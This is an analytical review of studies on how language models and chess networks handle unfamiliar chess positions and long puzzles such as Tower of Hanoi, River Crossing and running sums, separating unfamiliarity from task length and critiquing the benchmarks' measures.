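*Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* introduces Allie, a model trained to play like humans. Its preferred move was legal in 100% of positions from human games and 99.9% of positions from randomly generated games. When the player to move was in check, the figure stayed at 100% in human games but fell to 96.6% in random ones. Check leaves few legal moves, so an approximate grasp of the position is less likely to produce one. Unfamiliar positions alone barely affected the legality of Allie's moves, but they had a larger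 effect when legal moves were also harder to find.

*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (2024) reports a more direct measurement, the share of legal moves by move number. The researchers took a model trained on real games and tested it on sequences of random legal moves. Its share of legal next moves fell steadily as the sequences grew from 10 moves to 40. Longer random sequences are less like human games, which could explain the decline, but they are also harder to keep track of. Testing the model on human games of the same lengths would help separate the two explanations.

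*Learning Chess With Language Models and Transformers* (2022) describes a cruder test, in which researchers trained BERT, an older kind of language model, on only the first three moves of each game. They then had it play Stockfish at full strength, replacing any illegal move it proposed with one of Stockfish's. At move 35, 75% of its moves were valid. That is far too low to finish games unaided, but much higher than one would expect if the model had only memorised opening moves.

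*General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026) instead studies models trained only on games in which no king was ever in check, 9.1% of the total, and tests them at the first check of other games. In paired comparisons, a model with 9.7 million parameters favoured the right move 77% of the time, against 56% for a ranking based only on how common each move was. The model's training therefore generalised partly to checks, but not enough for it to handle them reliably.

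General-purpose models can even make legal moves more often as a game goes on. *ChessArena* (2025), a chess test for these models, reports that 87.05% of their moves were legal with at least 24 pieces on the board and 92.19% with 12 or fewer. Much of the difference was in outright illegal moves, which fell from 5.48% to 1.60%. Endgames are less crowded and have fewer possible moves to get wrong. Selection may also contribute, because models that break the rules early may never reach an endgame.

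The same researchers also tested models in a blindfold mode, where they had to reconstruct the board. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 did so correctly 5% of the time, and ByteDance's Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking 1% of the time. Chess-GPT, a tiny model, had a far more accurate internal representation of the board, presumably because it was trained only on millions of chess games.

How often a model's moves match a human's is a poor measure of how good those moves are. *Predicting Human Chess Moves* (2025) tested simple statistical models of move sequences and found that their accuracy was lowest at 50 half-moves, mid-game. The researchers suggest that players' choices vary more at that stage, but on closer analysis they attribute the drop mainly to players in two of their skill groups, whose moves often follow no pattern the models can detect. A model that matched human moves less often in the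 middle of the game might still be playing as well as before.

### Whole-game benchmarks in 2025 and 2026

*LLM CHESS* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 50 language models. Each played 30 games as Black against an opponent that picked legal moves at random. On each turn, a model could ask for the board, ask for a list of legal moves, or make a move. Every turn was a new conversation with no record of the game, so a model's play could not get worse because of a growing context or self-conditioning.

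Many models still did badly. Models without special training in reasoning won 0.7% of their games on average and lost 71.9% because they failed to follow the instructions, for example by repeatedly giving invalid commands. Reasoning models won 45.4% and lost 24.4% for the same reason. OpenAI's o3, at medium reasoning effort, won all 30 of its games.

These totals could arise without any decline within a game. The non-reasoning models' games lasted about 74 half-moves on average, or 37 turns for the model. A constant failure rate of just under 2% per turn would produce about as many losses as they had. The actual rate varied greatly between models and may also have varied within games, but Kolasani and colleagues publish only whole-game results and averages over all turns. For instance, they report that GPT-4.1-mini blundered on 31.3% of its turns and o4-mini at medium effort on 4.2%, where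 a blunder is a move that lowers the estimated chance of winning by at least 30 percentage points.

Even results broken down by move number would be hard to interpret here, because a random opponent leaves the known openings almost at once, so there are few familiar positions to compare with the rest of the game. Against a chess engine, o3 at low effort earned a rating of 758. Giving the models the previous moves did not visibly hurt their play. Grok 3 Mini's score rose from 61.7% to 75.0% and o4-mini's from 73.3% to 76.7%, although 30 games per setting is too few to show that the moves helped.

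*ChessBench* (2026), another public ranking of language models, scores each model's coherence by multiplying the share of its moves that are legal by the share of its games completed without an illegal move. Its July 2026 results appear in a summary that Anthropic's Claude wrote for a blog post by jonathan (2026), *Frontier LLMs Fail to Maintain an Internal Model*. GPT-5.4 had the highest coherence score, 0.915. Since neither share can exceed 1, at most 8.5% of its games contained an illegal move. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest playing strength, 1149 Elo, but its coherence score was 0.810, so up to 19% of its games could have contained one.

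The summary concludes that models lose track of the pieces a few dozen moves into a game. The scores can't show this because they don't record when the illegal moves happened. For a model that makes 40 moves per game, a constant legal-move rate of about 99.8%, the same as Chess-GPT's, would give a coherence of 0.915. The summary's other main evidence is that Claude Opus went from 8% legal moves to 73% when it was given a list of them. Such a list would equally help a model that had lost track of the position and one that knew the position but was bad at working out its legal moves.

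By October 2026, language models could play whole games at a much higher level. In *Language Models That Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*, Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) of Princeton present Queen, which joins a strong chess network to a small language model that explains its moves. Queen receives the current board directly, so it never has to reconstruct the position from a record of the moves. Its training resembled DAgger in using positions from the model's own games. In each of seven rounds, the researchers had the current version play thousands of games against Stockfish and kept the positions where the player to move had gone wrong, along with a sample of the others. They then trained the next version on improved analyses of these and other positions.

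Queen reached a rating of 2697 on a scale tied to Lichess, where the median grandmaster has 2730. On the same scale, Gemini 3.1 Pro reached 2201 and GPT-5.6 Sol 2071, both with high reasoning effort and no special chess training by the researchers. Each rating is based on 32 games and is uncertain by more than 100 points either way. All the games began from one of two very common openings. The published ratings cover only whole games, so they show that current general models can play whole games at a good club player's level or better, but not whether they play as well late in a game as early on.

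Gemini 3.1 Pro's rating is also more than a thousand points above the one *ChessBench* gave a preview version of the same model. Lichess ratings tend to be high and the reasoning settings may have differed, but a gap this large means that a whole-game rating depends as much on the test conditions as on the model.

Bhaskar and colleagues measured accuracy along the lines of play that Queen predicts in its explanations, which it has to produce without being shown the later boards. On 1,000 positions from human games, its first move avoided a serious mistake 97.1% of the time, but the whole line was free of mistakes only 66.6% of the time. If every move were as reliable as the first, the line would have to be about 14 half-moves long for the figure to fall that far. The example they print has four half-moves. If that is typical, Queen's accuracy drops as it predicts further ahead. For Gemini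 3.1 Pro the figures were 89.0% and 63.0%, a drop that a constant error rate would produce in about four half-moves.

Errors in tracking the pieces probably don't explain Queen's difficulty. At an earlier stage of training, the model answered questions about piece locations correctly 99.97% of the time, both for the current board and for boards one to eight moves ahead. On questions about legal moves, captures and checks, it scored 99.0% for the current board and 96.1% for the later ones.

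## Chess positions sorted by how familiar they are

Showing a model a single chess position, without the moves that led to it, rules out the effects of a growing move record and of earlier mistakes. If the model still does worse on unfamiliar positions, the remaining possible causes are unfamiliarity and difficulty.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) applied this test to general-purpose language models. The researchers gave the models each board in FEN, a compact notation that lists the pieces row by row, and asked for the strongest move with a short justification. The models' developers don't publish their training data, so the researchers used a database of more than 2.7 million games between strong players as a stand-in.

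The researchers built three sets of 500 positions. The first contains opening positions that occur in at least 1,000 games in the database. For the second, they started from the normal setup, played ten random legal moves for each side, and kept only positions that weren't in the database. These positions still have most of their pieces and look roughly like openings. For the third, they put both kings and up to ten other pieces per side on random squares. Many of these positions could hardly arise in a real game.

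The researchers also simulated 50 games to see when positions stop being familiar, picking one of an engine's three best moves at every turn. The database's coverage was high at first, dropped quickly and reached its lowest point around move 30, with about 20 pieces left. It rose again from about move 49, but only because the researchers counted every position with seven or fewer pieces as covered, since complete tables of such endgames exist. A model has probably seen any given entry in those tables rarely, if at all.

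Pleiss and colleagues measured the quality of a move by its centipawn loss. A centipawn is a hundredth of the value of a pawn. If E₁ is the engine Stockfish's evaluation before the move and E₂ its evaluation afterwards, both from the mover's side, then

loss = min(max(0, E₁ − E₂), 1000)

A player who goes from half a pawn ahead to two and a half pawns behind has lost 300 centipawns, roughly the value of a knight. An illegal move counts as a loss of 1,000, the same as getting checkmated.

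### How often the models broke the rules

The share of illegal moves rose from set to set for nearly every model:

| Model and reasoning effort | Well-known openings | After 20 random half-moves | Randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 62.8% | 82.4% | 95.8% |
| GPT-4o | 14.4% | 28.0% | 67.6% |
| GPT-5, minimal | 3.0% | 21.0% | 65.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, lowest | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
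| Claude Opus 4.6, lowest | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| GPT-5, moderate | 0% | 0% | 12.4% |

The GPT models' figures come from moves written as a start and an end square, and the other two models' figures come from moves in standard chess notation. Each model gave its move in both forms, and the GPT models show the same pattern in both.

Claude's 72.0% rate of illegal moves on random boards is probably too high. The researchers capped its answers at 1,024 tokens (short chunks of text), and 200 of its 500 answers hit the cap. In all 200, Claude had started reasoning in free text, although the prompt asked for only a structured answer. Cut-off answers without a legal move counted as illegal. Among the other 300 answers, the rate was 54.3%. That figure may be too low, since Claude may have written most about the boards it found hardest.

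The average centipawn loss followed the same order. Gemini's was 14.0 on openings, 207.2 after random moves and 728.6 on random boards. The penalty for illegal moves makes up 516 points of that last figure, so it mostly reflects illegal moves rather than poor legal ones. The penalty also explains why the three GPT models at low effort scored worse than a program choosing legal moves at random, except for GPT-5 on familiar openings. When Pleiss and colleagues left out the illegal moves, GPT-5 was about four times better than that program on openings. On random boards, none of the three GPT models was better than chance.

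### Why legality is the stronger evidence

Finding a good move on a random board may be hard for reasons other than unfamiliarity, since the sets also differ in material and in the number of legal moves. Each side has pieces worth about 39 pawns in the openings and about 25 on the random boards, where one side may also start far ahead. The average number of legal moves is 26 in the openings, 31 after random moves and 20 on random boards.

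Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that learned through self-play, provides a rough control. With two seconds per position, its average loss was 3.91 on its best set and 53.73 on its worst, about 14 times as high. GPT-5's loss with minimal effort was about 16 times as high on random boards as on openings. Leela's moves were far better throughout, but its loss grew by nearly the same factor. This comparison can't show whether random boards are harder for everyone or Leela also suffers from unfamiliarity, since self-play doesn't produce such boards either.

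People might do worse on these boards as well. Chase and Simon (1973) describe a well-known finding that chess masters are much better than weaker players at reconstructing a position from memory, but lose this advantage when the same number of pieces are placed on random squares. A later paper, *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill*, reports that stronger players keep an advantage on random boards, though a much smaller one. These results suggest that human skill also depends heavily on familiar patterns, although they concern remembering a board rather than choosing a move. Pleiss and colleagues did not test people on their positions, and they accept that the decline in move quality could partly be an ordinary effect of novelty.

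They put more weight on legality. The rules are the same on every board, and anyone who knows them can check a move in a limited number of steps without judging who stands better. An unfamiliar board should slow a careful player but not lead to illegal moves. They cite an experiment in which human experts and novices had to detect checks. Both groups made errors less than 1% of the time, whether the pieces appeared as the usual symbols or as unfamiliar letters. This is only indirect support, because the unfamiliar element was the notation and the task was much simpler than choosing a move on a full board.

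### Check accounts for most of the illegal moves

Legal moves are also harder to find in some positions than in others. A player in check has to get out of it, which rules out most moves that would otherwise be legal. The side to move was in check in 0.4% of the openings, 3.4% of the positions after random moves and 54% of the random boards. The procedure for placing pieces on the random boards ruled out checks against the other side but not against the side to move. A model that moved each piece correctly but often left its king in check would therefore do badly on the random boards even if random placement had no other effect.

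On one of the random boards, White was in check and could escape by moving the king, after which Black couldn't have stopped a white pawn from becoming a queen. GPT-3.5 tried to promote the pawn at once, and GPT-5 with minimal effort tried to capture something with a knight. Both moves were illegal because they left White in check. With moderate effort, GPT-5 responded to the check with a legal capture, but the move lost 992 centipawns.

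Positions in check account for 57% to 97% of all illegal moves on random boards, depending on the model. With moderate effort, GPT-5 proposed illegal moves on 21.9% of the random boards where it was in check and on only 0.9% of the others. The failure is therefore much narrower than it appears from the overall rates, but check doesn't explain all of it. In positions without check, every model still broke the rules more often on random boards than after random moves. GPT-4o's rate in these positions was 32.7% after random moves and 51.7% on random boards.

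One way to tell whether checks are hard for these models or just unfamiliar is to vary the training data. Nobody outside the companies can do this for GPT-5, but *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* reports an experiment of this kind on small chess models. The researchers left the replies to check in the game records but gave a model with 64 million parameters no training signal for predicting them. On 8,313 positions with a king in check, this model gave 48% of its probability to moves that would have been legal without the check, compared with 2% for a model of the same size with the full training signal.

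Both models faced the same positions, so difficulty can't explain the gap. A lack of training on one kind of situation was enough to cause illegal moves. The gap also closed quickly once the researchers restored the missing signal. The first million tokens, 0.9% of the data a new model would have needed to learn the skill, moved a third of the probability away from moves that ignored the check.

What the models learned was narrow, though. In a smaller model trained only on games without checks, the researchers added 3,072 examples of replies to knight checks. A player can't block a knight's check by putting a piece in between. The probability the model gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90% for new knight checks, but it fell from 39% to 35% in positions where blocking was the only legal reply.

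This doesn't carry over directly to GPT-5. About 7% of positions in ordinary games involve a check, so a model trained on much of the web has many examples in its training data. But the random boards contain checks from unusual directions with unusual pieces nearby. The human-like model Allie also had trouble with such unusual checks. It handled checks perfectly in human games but less well in random ones.

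### A board in only one notation

Pleiss and colleagues tested two ways of writing the answer but only one way of describing the board. A language model reads text as tokens, and common strings tend to form longer, more familiar tokens. The description of a famous opening may therefore be easier for the model to read than that of a random board, regardless of the chess itself. The researchers reply that a model which needs familiar strings to follow fixed rules is still relying on familiarity. That seems fair, but the remedy would be different, because a model that misreads the board might only need a clearer description, such as a list of pieces and squares.

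Prompt wording can also matter a great deal, at least for weak models. Tang (2026), in *Generalization or Memorization?*, asked two general language models with about 3 billion parameters for moves in checkmate puzzles, then added the position's evaluation to the prompt. One model's share of legal moves rose from 5.5% to 20.0%, and the other's fell from 19.3% to 3.1%, although both had been trained on the same text corpus. Newer models are probably less sensitive to the prompt, but this result is a reason not to treat a legal-move rate from a single prompt as a fixed property of a model.

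### What reasoning adds, in points and in percentages

Reasoning at length before answering improved GPT-5's play on all three sets. In the main scoring, moderate reasoning effort reduced its average loss on openings to 11.72 centipawns, which is very strong play. Its average loss on random boards was still 298.81 centipawns, about a knight's value per move.

Pleiss and colleagues conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorised knowledge, because it cut the loss by 77% on openings and 65% on random boards. The ratio of random-board loss to opening loss therefore grew from about 16 to about 25. In centipawns, however, reasoning cut the loss more on random boards (by nearly 550) than on openings (by about 40). The researchers prefer percentages because the openings had little loss to remove.

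That is a sensible precaution, but the percentages depend on how one treats illegal moves. The researchers also published results scored from the start and end squares, with and without those moves:

| Positions | Moves counted | Loss, minimal effort | Loss, moderate effort | Reduction | Reduction in % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openings | All | 55.5 | 9.3 | 46 | 83% |
| After random moves | All | 440.8 | 69.5 | 371 | 84% |
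| Random boards | All | 838.0 | 286.8 | 551 | 66% |
| Openings | Legal only | 26.3 | 9.3 | 17 | 65% |
| After random moves | Legal only | 292.1 | 69.5 | 223 | 76% |
| Random boards | Legal only | 537.2 | 185.8 | 351 | 65% |

Among legal moves, the loss on random boards is about 20 times the loss on openings at either level of effort, so the relative gain from reasoning is the same on both and the gap doesn't widen. In this scoring, the widening comes from illegal moves, which reasoning eliminated on openings and reduced from 65.0% to 12.4% on random boards. The legal-only comparison may understate the gain on random boards. With minimal effort, GPT-5 found a legal move on only 35% of them, presumably the easier ones, while the moderate-effort results also include many of the harder ones.

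The argument from token use is even weaker. GPT-5 used an average of 3,426 tokens on each opening and 16,953 on each random board. Pleiss and colleagues divide the percentage gains by these numbers and get an improvement of 22.5% per 1,000 tokens on openings and 3.8% on random boards. But a loss can't fall by more than 100%, so even perfect play on every random board with the same number of tokens would have scored only 5.9%. Any position that takes many tokens to work out will score low on this measure. In centipawns saved per 1,000 tokens, the improvement on random boards is nearly three times that on openings.

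GPT-5's rate of illegal moves on random boards fell by about four fifths with reasoning. Such boards give a model little to retrieve from memory, so it is hard to argue that reasoning only helps it retrieve what it has memorised. These results don't prove that the model reasons from the rules, and the remaining gap in move quality could be due to unfamiliarity or difficulty.

The same choice of measure affects another of the researchers' conclusions, that progress on unfamiliar positions is slowing with each generation of models. The loss on random boards fell by 9.1% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, and by 5.7% from GPT-4o to GPT-5 with minimal reasoning. Raising GPT-5's reasoning effort to moderate reduced the loss by a further 65%, far more than the two generational steps combined. Reasoning has been one of the main improvements in recent models, so leaving it out makes the trend look worse than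 it is.

### Networks trained only on chess

With a specialised network, researchers know exactly what the training data contained. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a 270-million-parameter network to predict Stockfish's preferred move from a single board. From more than 500 million training positions, they removed every board that only a promoted pawn could explain, such as one with three white queens or with two bishops of one side on squares of the same colour. Then they tested the network on boards of those kinds and on some stranger ones:

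| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches Stockfish's first choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed kinds | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Boards with too many pieces of one kind | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Boards with 3 to 15 white knights and 2 to 4 rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

The shuffled starting positions come from Chess960, a variant that rearranges the pieces behind the pawns and keeps nearly all the other rules. They provide the test the first section called for, an unfamiliar state at the first step, before anything else could have gone wrong. The network proposed illegal moves in 3.5% of them, compared with none in ordinary positions, so the effect is real but small.

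The right-hand column is harder to interpret because several moves in a starting position are about equally good, so a strong player will often differ from Stockfish. Puzzles make a fairer comparison because each has a single good move at nearly every step. On puzzles of the removed kinds, the network's first-move accuracy was only 2.8 percentage points lower, and its share of complete solutions fell from 58.8% to 54.7%.

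The network's illegal moves again involved king safety. All four on the unfamiliar puzzles involved a pinned piece, one that can't move because it shields its own king. On the boards full of knights, Black has only a king, so White can't be in check and none of its pieces can be pinned. The 90.2% therefore shows only that the network mostly knows how the pieces move, not whether it would notice a threat to its king on such a strange board.

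In whole games, the network's strategy suffered more than the legality of its moves. In a tournament with the five weakest levels of Stockfish, which serves as a control as it did for Chess-GPT's random openings, the network came third at standard chess and fifth at Chess960. It came last in Horde, a variant in which White has 36 pawns and no king, although about 96% of its moves were still legal. As Black in Horde, it had to capture every white piece, a goal it had never trained for, and won 76 of 250 games. *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, a later version of the study, describes the network's rule-following as robust and its strategy as more limited.

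The size of the decline depends on the opponent. On Lichess, where it played both people and bots, Mészáros and colleagues' network was rated 1550 in standard chess and 1571 in Chess960. They suggest that human opponents lose their memorised openings too, so the network falls behind only against engines. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024) describes a smaller network that reached 2054 in standard blitz games but only 1539 in Chess960 against bots. Lichess rates the two games separately, so neither pair of ratings measures the change in strength exactly.

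In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues trained probes to recognise six strategic ideas in the activations of the 270-million-parameter network from *Amortized Planning*. These ideas included control of the centre and a knight on a strong, well-protected square. Probes trained on standard chess were less accurate on positions from Chess960 games. Lomasov and colleagues describe the drop as 10 to 20% and conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns.

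The researchers' own table shows a milder decline. Across the six ideas and three kinds of probe, accuracy fell by 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, with an average of 7.6, and it fell by 10 points or more in only four of the 18 cases. It is also unclear whether the network caused the decline. The probes were trained on standard positions, so they could fail on Chess960 even if the network represented the same ideas there in a slightly different way. Training new probes on Chess960 didn't settle this, because the researchers had only 240 such positions.

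The training positions had a far larger effect in Tang's experiments with KinGPT, a 25-million-parameter model. One version, trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions, made legal moves 98.5% of the time on new checkmate puzzles. The rate was only 28.3% for another version, trained on 54,681 positions from games between versions of Stockfish. Tang attributes the difference mainly to the kind of positions in the training data.

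But the first version also had 244 times as many positions. The second went over each position about 12 times as often, which would encourage it to memorise boards instead of learning how pieces move. Training a version on 54,681 puzzles or testing the second version on new positions from Stockfish games would separate the two explanations. Without either test, the comparison shows that a small model can fail badly outside its training data, but not how much of the failure is due to unfamiliar kinds of position. Mészáros and colleagues' network suggests that, with enough varied data, the share of legal moves can fall only slightly in unfamiliar positions.

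### Newer models

The newest model in Pleiss and colleagues' study came out in February 2026. Later models almost always play legal moves in ordinary games. In chessbenchllm's ranking, *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, 99.2% of GPT-6 Astra's moves were legal at medium effort over 14 games, and 98.2% of Claude Fable 5.2's were legal at high effort over 11 games. chessbenchllm gives its models the earlier moves and the current board in two forms, which is more information than the FEN alone.

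However, a high rate in ordinary games is weak evidence of how a model will do on strange boards. Gemini 3 Flash reaches 97.9% in the same ranking at medium effort, but more than half of its moves on Pleiss and colleagues' random boards were illegal at its lowest effort. The two tests differ in reasoning effort as well as in positions, so this comparison doesn't cleanly measure the gap either.

Bhaskar and colleagues also gave recent models 1,000 tactical puzzles from Lichess. At high effort, GPT-5.6 Sol's first move avoided a serious mistake on 81.9% of the puzzles, compared with 86.8% of the positions from human games. The puzzles were harder, but they aren't necessarily less familiar, since Lichess publishes its puzzles and models may have trained on them.

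Epoch AI's *Chess Puzzles* (2025) avoids that kind of contamination by generating new positions. Each game starts with six random moves by both sides, and Stockfish then continues at a randomly chosen strength. Each of the 100 puzzles is a position with a single best move that the player missed. When Epoch AI published the benchmark in December 2025, every leading model had solved fewer than 40%. Five human players each tried 20 of the puzzles, and the best two solved 75%.

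This is the kind of human comparison that Pleiss and colleagues lacked, although the sample is small and the model scores are a year old. It has no matching set of familiar positions, so a low score could again mean the puzzles are either unfamiliar or hard. Pleiss and colleagues have made their data and code public, so others could run GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 on the same 1,500 positions, with reasoning and with the checks counted separately. This would show whether any of the gap in legality remains after GPT-5 narrowed it.

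## Long puzzles and running sums: unfamiliarity separated from length

Tests on single chess boards show the effect of unfamiliarity without the effect of length. The converse experiment lengthens a task while keeping its steps much the same. Puzzles suit this experiment because a researcher can make one bigger by adding a piece, and a short program can check every move.

### A hundred correct moves in one puzzle, four in another

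In *The Illusion of Thinking*, a paper from Apple, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models on four kinds of puzzle at increasing sizes, with 25 runs per model and size. The paper became known for reporting that accuracy falls almost to zero beyond a certain size. It also includes a comparison of two puzzles that is relevant to familiarity.

Tower of Hanoi has three pegs and a stack of disks, with the largest at the bottom. The solver must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 1,023 for ten.

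In River Crossing, several actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat that can't travel empty. No actor may be with another actor's agent, on either bank or in the boat, unless their own agent is there too. Three pairs with a two-person boat need 11 crossings.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet in thinking mode solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time. With ten disks, it made its first mistake around move 100. In River Crossing with three pairs, it made its first mistake around move 4.

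Length can't explain why a model completes a 31-move Tower of Hanoi puzzle and fails an 11-move River Crossing puzzle. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger River Crossing puzzles are scarce on the web, so the models rarely saw them in training. They also considered whether River Crossing is harder because it offers more choices per move, but argue that at these small sizes, an 11-move puzzle has far fewer possible move sequences than a 255-move Hanoi puzzle.

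Familiarity explains the failures within Hanoi less well. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the complete shortest solution for ten, because the ten smallest disks must be moved first. Yet Claude got through more than 100 moves with ten disks and failed before move 50 with 12. The early positions differ only in the two extra disks, which sit untouched at the bottom. If the positions around move 50 were too unfamiliar, the ten-disk runs should have failed there as well. Some of the difference may be chance, but it resembles Zhao's arithmetic result, in which asking for a longer chain lowered accuracy on the opening steps.

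A constant error rate doesn't fit the results either. One mistake per 100 moves would make about 27% of the five-disk runs fail, but hardly any of them failed.

### Impossible puzzles and unfinished lists

The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), appeared within days and credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing. Although Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, quotes Lawsen as saying that he intended it as obvious satire, some of its objections were sound.

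The most damaging objection was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three. Shojaee and colleagues had included such puzzles and counted the models as failing them. They dropped these puzzles in a revised version and pointed out that the models mostly fail starting at three pairs, where a solution exists.

Lawsen also argued that the Hanoi answers were too long to write out. At about ten tokens per move, a 64,000-token limit allows a solution for roughly 12 disks, and models sometimes wrote that they would stop to keep the answer short. When Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution for 15 disks, their programs were nearly always correct, though he ran only a few trials. He conceded that accuracy collapsed before nine disks, well short of the limit, and proposed that the models chose to stop early.

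Stopping early doesn't explain the errors Shojaee and colleagues recorded, because it would leave a list of moves unfinished, and these lists went wrong about a tenth of the way through the ten-disk solution. Writing a program that solves the puzzle shows that a model knows the procedure, but carrying it out move by move for hundreds of moves is a separate task. When the researchers put the Hanoi procedure in the prompt, the models still failed at about the same puzzle sizes.

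They report the same for Checker Jumping, in which red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides. This result adds less evidence than it seems to, because the procedure they supplied was to try possible moves and back up when stuck, so the model still had to search for the solution.

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, tested the output limit directly. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few Hanoi moves at a time, with each request starting from the position it had reached. It still failed consistently on puzzles with about eight or more disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, often making legal moves that shuffled disks back and forth without making progress.

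The length of a single answer is therefore not the main problem. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues conclude that the larger puzzles are structurally too complex for the model, but occasional errors on individual moves could also explain their result. Splitting the work into short requests doesn't reduce the number of moves the model must get right, and a model with 99% accuracy per move would complete all 255 moves of the eight-disk puzzle only about 8% of the time.

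### Easy moves and hard moves

Lawsen's remaining objection is that the number of moves is a poor measure of difficulty. The Tower of Hanoi takes many moves, but a solver who knows a simple rule never has to look ahead. On every other move, the smallest disk goes to the next peg in a fixed direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't use that disk.

Lawsen contrasts Hanoi with a block-stacking puzzle, but the point applies equally to River Crossing. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that River Crossing's safety rule has to hold after every crossing, and that a single unsafe position invalidates the whole attempt. Some necessary moves also look wrong, such as when two people have to row back together halfway through the three-pair solution.

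Dellibarda Varela and colleagues reran River Crossing using only solvable puzzles, running each ten times. Gemini 2.5 Pro reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, which take up to 200 moves. It struggled most with five pairs and a boat for three, followed by four pairs with the same boat.

The 100-pair puzzle is easy because everyone can stay with their partner. Two pairs row across, one pair rows back, and repeating this gets everyone over in 197 crossings. With a boat for three, this method fails and the solver has to plan. The web presumably holds fewer worked examples with 100 pairs than with five, so if scarcity of large puzzles were the main obstacle, models should have done worse with 100 pairs than with five.

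Familiarity could still matter, because rowing two pairs over and one back may be a familiar pattern even if nobody has written it out for 100 pairs. The number of matching examples in the training data doesn't determine what a system treats as similar, which was also a difficulty with KataGo's cyclic groups.

But the scarcity of large puzzles can't explain a failure with three pairs. The three-pair puzzle is centuries old and usually features jealous husbands and their wives, with the same rule and the same 11 crossings. If unfamiliarity caused the failure, the unusual wording is the likelier reason. In a two-pair run that Shojaee and colleagues print, Claude 3.7 Sonnet treats a legal position as a violation. Giving a model both the actors-and-agents version and the husbands-and-wives version would test this, because the moves are identical.

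The researchers didn't count River Crossing examples in any training data. They inferred that examples were scarce from the same failures the scarcity is supposed to explain. Their paper's results on AIME, an American mathematics contest, are a somewhat better hint that familiarity matters. The models they tested did worse on the 2025 edition than on the 2024 edition, whose problems had had more time to enter training data, while human contestants did better on the 2025 edition. This is still only suggestive, because different people took the two contests.

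### A million moves, each from a fresh start

Researchers can test whether the late positions in the Tower of Hanoi are themselves difficult for a model. They can give it any position from the solution, without the moves that led to it, and ask for the next move.

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested models on the Towers of Hanoi one move at a time. Each call gave the model the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for the next move and the resulting position. The researchers estimated error rates from a random sample of moves, always starting from correct positions. Some models erred more often than others, but each model's error rate stayed stable as the number of disks grew.

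A model is unlikely to have seen most of the positions in a large Hanoi puzzle, so unfamiliar positions do little harm here as long as the model has the strategy and a correct starting point. The late moves aren't harder either. The number of moves and the growing record are therefore likelier causes of the collapse. The evidence is indirect because it compares one team's results on single moves with another's on whole solutions, although both teams tested OpenAI's o3-mini.

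They then solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without error. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without special reasoning training. For each move, the system sampled answers until one led every other by three votes. It threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, since these were often signs of confusion.

The arithmetic shows why voting matters so much. If each answer is right with probability p and all wrong answers agree with one another, a lead of k votes picks the right answer with probability

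1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

If each move is correct with probability p = 0.999, a run through the puzzle without voting would contain about 1,000 mistakes. Requiring a three-vote lead reduces the chance of a mistake to about one in a billion per move, which gives the whole run a 99.9% chance of success. This assumes that errors are independent, which they mostly were, although one move needed 18 rounds of voting.

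*LEAD* (2026) compared two ways of helping models through long puzzles: shortening the record and giving the model each step as a separate task. Separating the steps helped more and was the main source of reliable performance across models. A fresh start therefore seems to help in ways that a shorter record alone does not.

### A sum in which every step is alike

Even in Hanoi, the positions change as the puzzle goes on, so Sinha and colleagues designed a calculation in which almost nothing changes. They give the model a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. On every turn the model receives one word, adds its number to the running total and reports the new total. If "apple" is 23 and "chair" is −40, the right answers are 23 and then −17.

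The model doesn't need to plan or remember any facts, because the prompt contains the list and each turn names the word to use. The hundredth step is the same kind as the first, except that the total has typically grown to several hundred, which makes the addition slightly harder.

Sinha and colleagues tested seven open models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% task accuracy within 15 turns.

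Compounding errors explain only part of this. To fall below 50% within 15 turns at a constant error rate, a model would have to get more than 4% of its steps wrong from the start. Accuracy measured turn by turn also declined. Larger models lasted longer, although even the mid-sized ones were close to perfect on the first step.

### Editing the record

As the sum goes on, the record gets longer and fills up with the model's mistakes. To separate the effects of length and mistakes, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones in the same format, chose what share of them would be wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

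When every earlier answer is correct, any drop in performance between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from the longer record or the slightly larger totals. If performance drops further as more of the earlier answers are wrong, the errors must be the cause.

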